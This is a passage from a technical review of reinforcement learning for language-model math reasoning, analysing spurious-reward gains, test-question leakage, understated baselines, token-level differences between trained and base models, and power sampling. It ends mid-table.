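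Some of the improvement may also come from changes in how the model writes its answers. The main grader accepted a correct number even if the response ignored the requested format. With a stricter grader, 11 of the 15 random-reward runs that had finished at 50% or higher scored zero, and none scored above 43%. These runs didn't succeed by learning the requested format, but they could have dropped some other habit that caused correct answers to be marked wrong. One untrained OLMo-3 checkpoint often invented another question after answering the first, and the grader could take its number from that added text. Ignoring everything after the first block of text raised the checkpoint's score from 15.5% to 53%.

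The stages came in a similar order in other tests, although the timing depended on the task. With correct rewards, the best OLMo-2 run from the 462-billion-token checkpoint reached 97.5% on questions about invented facts given in the prompt, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. The smaller SmolLM2-1.7B did not reach the third stage at any checkpoint tested. OLMo-3-7B reached it late in mid-training, with a mean gain of about 18 points.

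### What correct rewards add

Random rewards contain no information about correct answers, so the gains from them must have come from the model, the prompts and the random changes to the weights, and sometimes partly from the choice of run. Correct rewards could still teach the model something, because two kinds of training can raise the same score in different ways.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses changed differently with correct rewards than with random ones. With correct rewards, the share of responses containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. After 150 steps, it answered 263 of the 500 problems in words, compared with 90 with random rewards. Those 263 problems account for 94 of the 144 additional problems it solved. With random rewards, the problems answered in words account for only 23 of 78. Correct rewards also improved the model when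 Python was banned. So the difference between the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards and the 21.4-point gain with random ones doesn't isolate what the model learned from the answers.

The gap between correct and random rewards was widest for the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. The two conditions also differed in a small additional term in the training objective, which is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap. Wu and colleagues likewise found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on newly generated arithmetic only when the rewards were correct.

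The checker doesn't have to be reliable for the information to help. If it approves wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻, then the expected learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain in a survey of 58 studies. A fair coin has J = 0. In one experiment that they summarize, the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. When they reversed half of the rewards, the model didn't learn. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant, and its training collapsed when 30% were wrong.

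## Leaked test questions and understated baselines

The largest gains from random rewards and single problems come from Qwen2.5-Math models tested on MATH-500, whose problems have been public since 2021. A small update could raise such a score in two ways without improving the model's reasoning. If the pretraining data included the test questions and their solutions, the update may only make the model reproduce those solutions more often. If the experimenters tested the untrained model with a prompt that lowered its score, the update may only undo the prompt's effect. Either change could take very few bits, because the base model already contains the solutions or the ability.

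### Completing questions from their first half

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues cut test questions short and had models continue the text with greedy decoding. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. All figures in the table below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, except those in the Llama column.

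| Test | Qwen completes the question from 60% | Llama completes the question from 60% | Right answer, full question | Right answer from 60% | Right answer from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

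On AIME 2024, the model got four of the 30 answers right whether it saw the whole question or only 40% of it. On AIME 2025, which came out after the model, it got five right from the full questions and none when it saw only 60% of each. This difference is hard to explain unless the 2024 questions had leaked into the model's training data.

Llama's answer score is a poor comparison because the model solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 questions even when given the full text. In the same setup, it answered 2.4% correctly when given 60% of each question. The Instruct version of Llama is a fairer comparison, since it answered 43.6% correctly when given the full text and 15.0% when given 60% of it.

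A model may also have seen the questions even if its completion rate is low. Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0% of the MATH-500 questions, while Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version, completed 5.8%. Post-training evidently made the leaked text harder to extract.

### Arithmetic generated after the model's release

The completion test shows that questions leaked, but not that the leak causes the gains from random rewards. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, which they call RandomCalculation. Each problem uses 1 to 20 random operations to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, in separate runs, on 700 ten-step problems, and kept another 300 of each for testing.

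Many of the answers have long decimals, so an exact-match reward would almost always be zero. The researchers instead gave partial credit. If the model answers a and the correct answer is b, the reward is

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,585.9 earns about 0.95, and an answer 10% too low still earns 0.45.

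With these rewards, the model's score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and incorrect rewards gave at most small, unstable improvements on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers and penalizing right ones quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 scores because the questions had leaked, not because Qwen is strong in mathematics.

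The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because it both removed the leak and changed the type of problem. Habits that help on competition problems may not help with long calculations. The model gave consistently high probabilities to the digits of its MATH-500 answers, but widely varying ones to the digits of its ten-step answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to memory, but a model that is good at a type of problem would also assign high probabilities to its answers. New competition problems as hard as those in MATH-500 would make a better control.

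### Layers that may retrieve stored answers

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for where in the network recall happens. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards, and labelled a question "leakage" if the model got it wrong before training and right after.

They first used activation patching. They ran the base model, replaced one layer's output with that layer's output from the trained model on the same question, and checked whether the answer became correct. Patching the MLP part of a layer restored more correct answers than patching the attention part. The effect stayed strong through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, patching restored very few answers at any layer. Yan and colleagues infer that layers 18–20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adjust to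 the signal.

The main causal test replaced the MLP weights in some layers of the trained model with the base model's. The table gives accuracy on the "leakage" questions from two tests.

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Base | 78% | 50% |

Resetting three of the model's 28 layers therefore removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on the MATH-500 questions. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that the model had solved both before and after training. But keeping the trained weights only in layers 18–22 was not enough to raise accuracy on MinervaMath, which was 46%, compared with 50% for the base model.

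The main weakness is that a question is labeled as leaked because its result changed, whatever the reason. The base model's 78% shows that it could already solve most of the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly failed. The questions were also chosen because only one version of the model got them right, so almost any disturbance would lower the score on them more than on questions that both versions solved. MinervaMath is a doubtful example of leakage too, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of its questions in the test by Wu and colleagues.

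As a control, Yan and colleagues used the same labels on LiveMathBench, which shows no sign of leakage, and accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they reset. This suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation, but the test has only 100 questions and the trained model solves few of them.

They also changed the activity of individual neurons. At layer 18, weakening ten neurons lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. However, the method tends to select neurons that write tokens of the correct answer, so strengthening them could help even without a special memory circuit. In a sweep over all the layers, scores varied about as much at several other layers as at layer 18.

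A later test weakened 50 neurons only when a classifier reading layer 19 flagged a question as probably leaked. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly solved, and weakening the neurons made the model get 19 of the 128 wrong. It still answered the other 109 correctly, so most of the new successes didn't depend on those neurons. Weakening 50 random neurons instead would show how many of the 19 losses were due to recall. The classifier flagged none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

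The evidence is weaker in other models. Qwen3-8B had a similar pattern of layer changes, but patching didn't produce the same effect, and neither Llama nor OLMo showed the pattern.

### How much the prompt changes the untrained score

A gain can look too large even if no test questions leaked. Shao and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts before reinforcement learning. The last column below divides accuracy by the share of responses from which the software could extract an answer. This assumes that the software marked all other responses wrong.

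| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with an extractable answer | Accuracy among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| From *SimpleRL-Zoo* | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Formatting explains only part of the differences. The filler text raised the share of extractable answers by about five points, but accuracy rose by 19.

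Wu and colleagues got an even higher score by removing the chat template, the standard text that marks a question as a user's message. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it, using greedy decoding. It had learned in pretraining to continue plain text, not to take part in a conversation.

Recall of leaked solutions can't be the only reason that the template hurts, though plain text might aid recall by resembling the web pages where those solutions appeared. Averaged over 16 attempts per question, removing the template raised the score from 48.8% to 68.5% on MATH-500, from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench, and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025. The relative improvement was at least as large on the last two tests, which are newer.

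Alibaba's own researchers (Qwen Pilot, 2026) found that, during training, asking for answers after the word "Answer:" instead of in the base model's usual box made the model's reasoning less stable.

### Re-evaluating published gains

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and the paper on training with one problem. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developers' figures or with *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which re-tested many models under standard settings. Most of the papers understated the untrained model's score, and some of the trained models scored lower than the untrained model did when it was tested properly. Likely causes of the understated scores included unsuitable prompts and sampling temperatures, short response limits, and software that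 failed to extract answers.

*A Sober Look* reports a score of 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and two other papers report 63.6% and 64.8%. The table below shows the gains reported by Shao and colleagues, recalculated against two baselines: that 64.3% and the 72.2% scored without a chat template.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% | Gain over 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
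| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Incorrect answer | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

A low baseline also makes weak methods look closer to strong ones, because it adds the same number of points to every gain. Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from a baseline of 49.4%, but 46% from a baseline of 64.3%.

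These corrections mix scores from different setups. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the analysis, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a reader objected that a better test might raise the trained models' scores by the same 15 points. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should be re-tested, but said that to their knowledge the trained weights had not been released for these papers.

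An experiment by Shao and colleagues partly answers the objection. They trained the model separately with several of the prompts above, using the same prompt for training and testing. The runs with Qwen's default, "Math Problem:" and the *SimpleRL-Zoo* prompt ended at similar scores, although they had started up to 14 points apart. So a better prompt mainly raised the starting score, which left a smaller gain from training.

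### Random rewards with other algorithms

The training algorithm can also create a misleading gain. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards, using four algorithms. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses in its group, and uses neither clipping nor division by the standard deviation. REBEL fits changes in the model's probabilities to differences in reward. Both left performance flat with random rewards, as theory predicts for an average over many runs, and improved it with correct rewards. GRPO and PPO changed performance considerably even with random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

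They then tested GRPO without language, in a game with two choices that give the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever choice was more probable at the start, while the simplest policy-gradient algorithm did not. This supports the idea that GRPO can make already likely outputs more likely without useful feedback, even when there is nothing to memorize. It doesn't show that clipping is the only cause, since Chen and colleagues saw improvements without it. The opposite results from two seeds are also a reason to distrust any single run with random rewards.

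### Gains on tests with no known leak

The main reply to the leakage explanation is *Mirage or Method?*, by a different group also led by a researcher named Wu. This group repeated the completion test on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any of its Operation questions exactly, even when given 80% of the text. The group then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on synthetic logic puzzles with different rewards.

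| Model and test | Untrained | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 37.2% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8, with no sign that the questions had leaked. On the SynLogic puzzles, which both models rarely solved before training, only correct rewards produced a large gain. The group concludes that spurious rewards work when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the questions.

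The Operation results are stronger evidence against the leakage argument than against the baseline argument. Llama gained 8.4 points from the format reward, almost as much as from random rewards, so most of its gain from random rewards may come from presenting answers correctly. Qwen gained only 10 points from the format reward, 16 fewer than from random rewards, although a better prompt might also have raised its untrained score.

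Mao and colleagues provide other clean evidence. On arithmetic problems they generated from templates, the same random rewards had different effects on OLMo-2 depending on how far its pretraining had progressed. Chen and colleagues found gains in Llama and QwQ models, but this evidence is less decisive because they also relied mainly on MATH-500. In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi still treat clipping, leaked questions and model strength as competing explanations. They note the studies agree that any reward can look useful on a test released before the model.

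### Which findings depend on these tests

Leaked test questions and understated baselines most weaken the claim that random rewards teach Qwen2.5-Math to reason. The main evidence for that claim is improvement on a leaked test over an untrained score that a change of prompt can raise by about 20 points. The large gains reported from training 13 parameters may also be overstated, because published GSM8K scores for the same untrained model conflict.

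Training on one problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 79.2% on MATH-500, which is still 14.9 points above the corrected baseline of 64.3%, though the originally reported gain was 28.2 points. The close match between the results of training on one problem and on 1,209 needs more caution. A low baseline can't create the match, because both runs started from the same model, but it inflates the total gain and so can make a difference between the runs look small by comparison. Leaked questions could also produce a match if both runs mostly made the model recall the same solutions.

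Leaked questions and understated baselines are much less likely to distort the comparison between rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines compared two trained versions of the same model, and its main experiments used Llama, which could complete few MATH-500 questions when shown only part of them. The limit on the bits that rewards supply and the count of unchanged weights are unaffected by leaked questions and poor prompts, because neither depends on test scores.

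## Which token choices account for the gain

To see how training changed a model's behavior, researchers can run the base model and the trained model on the same text and find the positions where they would write different tokens. This is more direct than counting changed weights, which reveals little about behavior. Such positions are rare. Researchers have split the gain from training into parts by letting the trained model choose some tokens and the base model choose the rest.

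### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition problems, after removing any that duplicated AIME questions from 2022 or 2023. They tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then built a decoder that writes a response with both models:

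1. Both models read the problem and the response so far, and each computes its next-token probabilities.
2. The software compares the two models' most probable tokens.
3. If these differ, it adds the trained model's top token. If they are the same, it samples a token from the base model as usual.
4. Both models continue from the extended text.

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, roughly 250 per response. Pass@1 reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, the decoder recovered 106.6% of the gain (95.2% to 120.4%). On the same test, it recovered 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

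The high recovery partly follows from the method. If the base model always wrote its top token where the two models agree, the output would be identical to the trained model's under greedy decoding. The actual output differs only because the base model samples, so a score near the trained model's is expected. The more informative result is that the models' top tokens differ at only 4% of positions.

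In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had earlier swapped tokens in both directions between Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it, one by Zeng and colleagues using GRPO and a stronger one using DAPO. They swapped a token wherever the base and trained models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a set amount. The table gives results for AIME 2024.

| Swap | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
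|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO tokens into base model's text | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base tokens into GRPO model's text | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens into base model's text | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base tokens into DAPO model's text | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token. In the trained models' own responses, the next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and 98% for GRPO. Where they differed substantially, the trained model's top token was usually among the base model's top three.

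Meng and colleagues also compared the same base model with a version trained by SFT, and these two differed at many more positions than the base and RL-trained models did. The small number of differences after RL is therefore not just a result of mathematical text leaving little choice about the next token, which would make any two competent models often agree.

Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, replaced a base model's token when the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way matched the trained models' accuracy on AIME 2024, while replacing tokens at random helped far less.

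They also offer a reason why so few positions change. When training reinforces or penalizes a token of probability π, the gradient with respect to the model's next-token scores has a total size of

2|w|(1 − π),

where w is essentially the advantage. For a token with a probability of 0.99 this is 0.02|w|, and for one with a probability of 0.1 it is 1.8|w|, 90 times as much. Unlikely tokens therefore dominate the updates even though the model seldom samples them. When Huang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens from the rollouts, which together had about 5% of the probability, the trained model did substantially worse.

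### The first word

All 1,920 responses from the decoder in the AIME experiment began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself. In another test, they kept the full decoder rule but used the base model's top token at each disagreement.

| How the response was written | pass@1 | Share of the gain | pass@16 |
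|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Base model after "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% | 35.0% |
| Same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% | 36.7% |
| Decoder with the trained model's tokens | 18.4% | 91% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% | 40.0% |

One word recovered 35% of the gain, but this figure is uncertain because it comes from a 3.2-point difference, and the base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% in repeated runs. Starting with "Alright, I", which is closer to the trained model's usual opening, added only 1.6 points.

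*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that trained models on a single problem) found a larger effect. Starting Olmo-3-7B's responses with a period, a blank line and "Okay" raised its MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting Qwen3-14B's responses with "Alright," raised its score from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version.

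They found these openings without using correct answers. For each model, they listed 20 openings it was already likely to write, sampled 16 responses with each opening to 30 practice problems, and kept the opening that led to the most consistent final answers. The base models used the chosen openings about 14% and 4% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised these shares to 65% and 58%. A code based on the base model's probabilities could specify such an opening in three to five bits, and the same opening works for every problem.

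Opening with "Okay" has this effect because the word begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, so writing it makes the model continue as those examples do. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training set of 10 billion tokens and trained the model on it. When forced to open with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4%. In one case, the model trained on unedited data invented a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one in the prompt.

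Longer responses don't fully explain the improvement. The "Okay" opening increased Olmo's average length from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but responses with the opening were also more accurate than those without it under the same length limit. Some other openings made responses even longer and lowered accuracy.

Several differences could explain why the opening recovered much more of the gain here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues allowed almost four times as many tokens, and their main results come from MATH-500, which is easier than AIME. Their Qwen model was also trained on MATH for only 300 steps, so the gain the opening had to match may have been smaller. In both studies, though, part of the gain came from a better opening, much as forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with a sentence about Python had raised its score.

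### Later choices and the rules that failed to imitate them

After the same "Alright" opening, the trained model's later tokens added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's top token where the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points, so most of the later benefit came from the trained model's choices rather than from avoiding random sampling. Those choices may also work better after this opening than after another, so the shares from the opening and the later tokens cannot be treated as independent.

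Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and 2.6% were opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re". Some of the pauses came at useful moments. In one response, the base model had just added 404 and 405 when the trained model supplied "Wait", and a check for double counting followed.

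The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Simple rules for adding it made the base model worse. Forcing "Wait" whenever the model began a new section heading after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Forcing it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens lowered pass@1 to 6.3%, and all 282 responses with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong. These rules were crude and also interrupt reasoning that is going well. A rule learned from data might do better.

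The decoder also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. Across 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), the decoder 9.7 and the trained model 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, the decoder solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, a difference of 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). The base model solved 61.6%, and the decoder's lead over it could be noise (interval −0.3 to 10.7 points).

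Mixing whole responses didn't have the same effect. The researchers chose one of the two models at random for each attempt, in proportions that matched the decoder's pass@1, and this mixture solved 61.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. All these comparisons allow equal numbers of attempts, but the decoder has to run both models for every token. The results also complicate the dispute over pass@k, because the trained model's choices were more useful when combined with the base model than its own pass@256 would suggest.

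### Why few changed tokens can reflect a lot of learning

Changing 4% of the tokens can affect the whole response, because every later token depends on the text before it. The decoder's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248, even though 96% of their tokens came from the base model.

The decoder also has to run the trained model at every step to find where its token choices differ from the base model's. This is true even though changing only a few tokens may improve the results a lot.

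The base model's uncertainty indicates where a token choice matters, but not which token to write. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier, using mainly measures of this uncertainty, to find the positions where the two models' probabilities differ most. It ranked a position with a large difference above one without in 97–98% of pairs. But neither resampling from the base model at these positions nor forcing fixed words at similar ones improved accuracy.

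The number of bits gives another reason for caution. If the positions were arbitrary, specifying which 4% of 6,217 tokens to change would take

6,217 × H(0.04) ≈ 6,217 × 0.242 ≈ 1,500 bits,

about seven times the size of the 13-parameter adapter. The base model's uncertainty makes the positions partly predictable, so the real figure is lower. But the list would be useless for the next problem, which needs different changes. The trained model can produce suitable changes for each new problem, and the share of tokens it changes doesn't measure how much information that ability takes.

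### Does training only sharpen the base model?

Some researchers describe reinforcement learning as "sharpening", which means making responses that are already likely even more likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, turned this into a test that needs no training. If the base model gives a whole response x the probability p(x), their method, called power sampling, aims to draw responses with probability proportional to

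p(x)^α, with α > 1.

The method raises the probability of each response to the power α = 4, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It never checks whether an answer is right. If it fully reproduced the gain from training, that gain would require no information about which answers are right.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately, while power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose a model writes two-token responses, with probability 0.44 for "ab" and 0.28 each for "ba" and "bb", and let α be 2. Low temperature squares the probabilities of the first token, giving weights of 0.44² ≈ 0.19 for "a" and 0.56² ≈ 0.31 for "b", so it favors "b". Power sampling squares the probability of each response, giving 0.44² ≈ 0.19 for "a" and 0.28² + 0.28² ≈ 0.16 for "b", so it favors "a", which leads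 to the most likely response.

Exact power sampling would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated revision. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, and the software then picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it. The new version x′ replaces the old version x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]},

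where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ as a revision of x. After ten proposals the model goes on to the next block. The whole procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so most of the improvement didn't require power sampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling brought Qwen2.5-7B to 62.2%, above the 56.1% of a version trained on mathematics with GRPO.

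Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger baseline, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The table gives pass@1.

| Base model and test | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
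| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training across the models tested, including a Llama model. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling and no meaningful improvement over greedy decoding.

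The sampler may be part of the cause. It raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) got better results from base models by restarting at positions where the next token was most uncertain, instead of at random positions.

More accurate sharpening isn't reliably better. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution they target with realistic amounts of compute. A simple method that keeps the most likely partial responses and continues from them reproduced most of the samplers' gains. When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution much more closely, accuracy was higher than with low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. *Beyond Distribution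 Sharpening* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with correctness rewards consistently outperformed sharpening in 4B models, while training a model to sharpen its own distribution eventually made it collapse.

These results are evidence against the claim that training only makes likely responses more likely, whether or not they are right. Training may still use the checker's verdicts to favor correct responses that the base model could already produce. In Karan and Du's comparison, the GRPO model's responses were concentrated among those with the highest probability under the base model, but favoring likely responses without a checker did not match the GRPO model's performance on AIME.

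### Closeness to the base model and forgetting

Changing the outputs less may also protect a model's other abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use in separate experiments. They did dozens of training runs with different settings, using SFT in some and GRPO without a KL penalty in others. For mathematics, the SFT examples were solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

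At the same score on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than models trained with SFT. Reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated tests, while SFT lowered scores substantially, most of all after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base and trained models, KL(base ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic fit to this divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting among the language models. In a toy experiment, a small network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity. There, the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

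Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy experiment to test whether closeness to the base network in itself reduces forgetting. Any even digit was an acceptable label for an even image, so many sets of labels were correct. They calculated the correct labels closest to the base network's own outputs and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the chemistry experiment, two methods that trained on the model's own responses stayed closer to the base model than two that used outside text, regardless of whether the methods also penalized wrong answers.

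A short calculation shows why training on a model's own responses need not move it far. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. The closest distribution that is always right keeps the correct responses in their original proportions and drops the rest, and its KL divergence from the base model is

KL(new ‖ base) = log₂(1/p) bits.

This is 1 bit if the model already succeeds half the time and 3.3 bits if it succeeds one time in ten. Over a response of several thousand tokens, a change this small could leave most next-token probabilities nearly unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest correct solution under idealized conditions that real neural networks don't generally satisfy.

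Other work agrees that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but gives weaker support to the explanation that its outputs stay closer to the original model's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found the same difference in forgetting. In its simulations, however, SFT could forget less when the starting distribution had a single peak, which suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage depends on that distribution. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence, so closeness in outputs doesn't predict forgetting in every setting. Shenfeld and colleagues also used only one language model, with 3B parameters, for their reinforcement learning runs on language models.

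## Whether small updates teach new abilities

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores while changing few of its token choices, but a small change could still teach the model a new ability. Training is elicitation if the model learns to reliably use an ability it already had, and teaching if the model gains a new one. Both can raise pass@1 by the same amount, so researchers need other tests to tell them apart.

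### Tests that could separate elicitation from teaching

One test compares coverage, meaning pass@k at large k, before and after reinforcement learning. Training that only elicits existing abilities should raise pass@1 but leave coverage roughly unchanged, while training that teaches new ones should raise both.

A stricter test looks for problems that the trained model solves and the base model never does. But a base model that fails every attempt might succeed with more attempts, because a language model gives every text a nonzero probability. If a model fails a problem n times in a row, its success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures the rate could still be 0.3%, and selecting the successful responses would take only log₂(1/0.003) ≈ 8 bits.

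Experimenters can also check whether training transfers to new combinations of skills. They make sure a model has each skill separately, train it on some combinations, and test it on others. Memorized answers can't explain success on the new combinations. They also have to test the base model on these combinations, since it might already have been able to combine the skills.

### A ten-bit choice, and a chain of them

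Suppose a base model produces a successful line of reasoning once in 1,000 attempts. Selecting that line takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. If training makes the model produce it almost every time, pass@1 rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. But the base model already had the ability, and the coverage test would detect it, because the base model has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 98% chance in 4,096.

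Suppose a problem needs several such choices in a row, and the base model gets each one right once in 1,000 tries, independently of the others. The last column assumes that training raises the success rate of each choice to 99%.

| Choices in a row | Base model's success rate | Base model's pass@1,024 | Bits to select | pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 64% | 10 | 99% |
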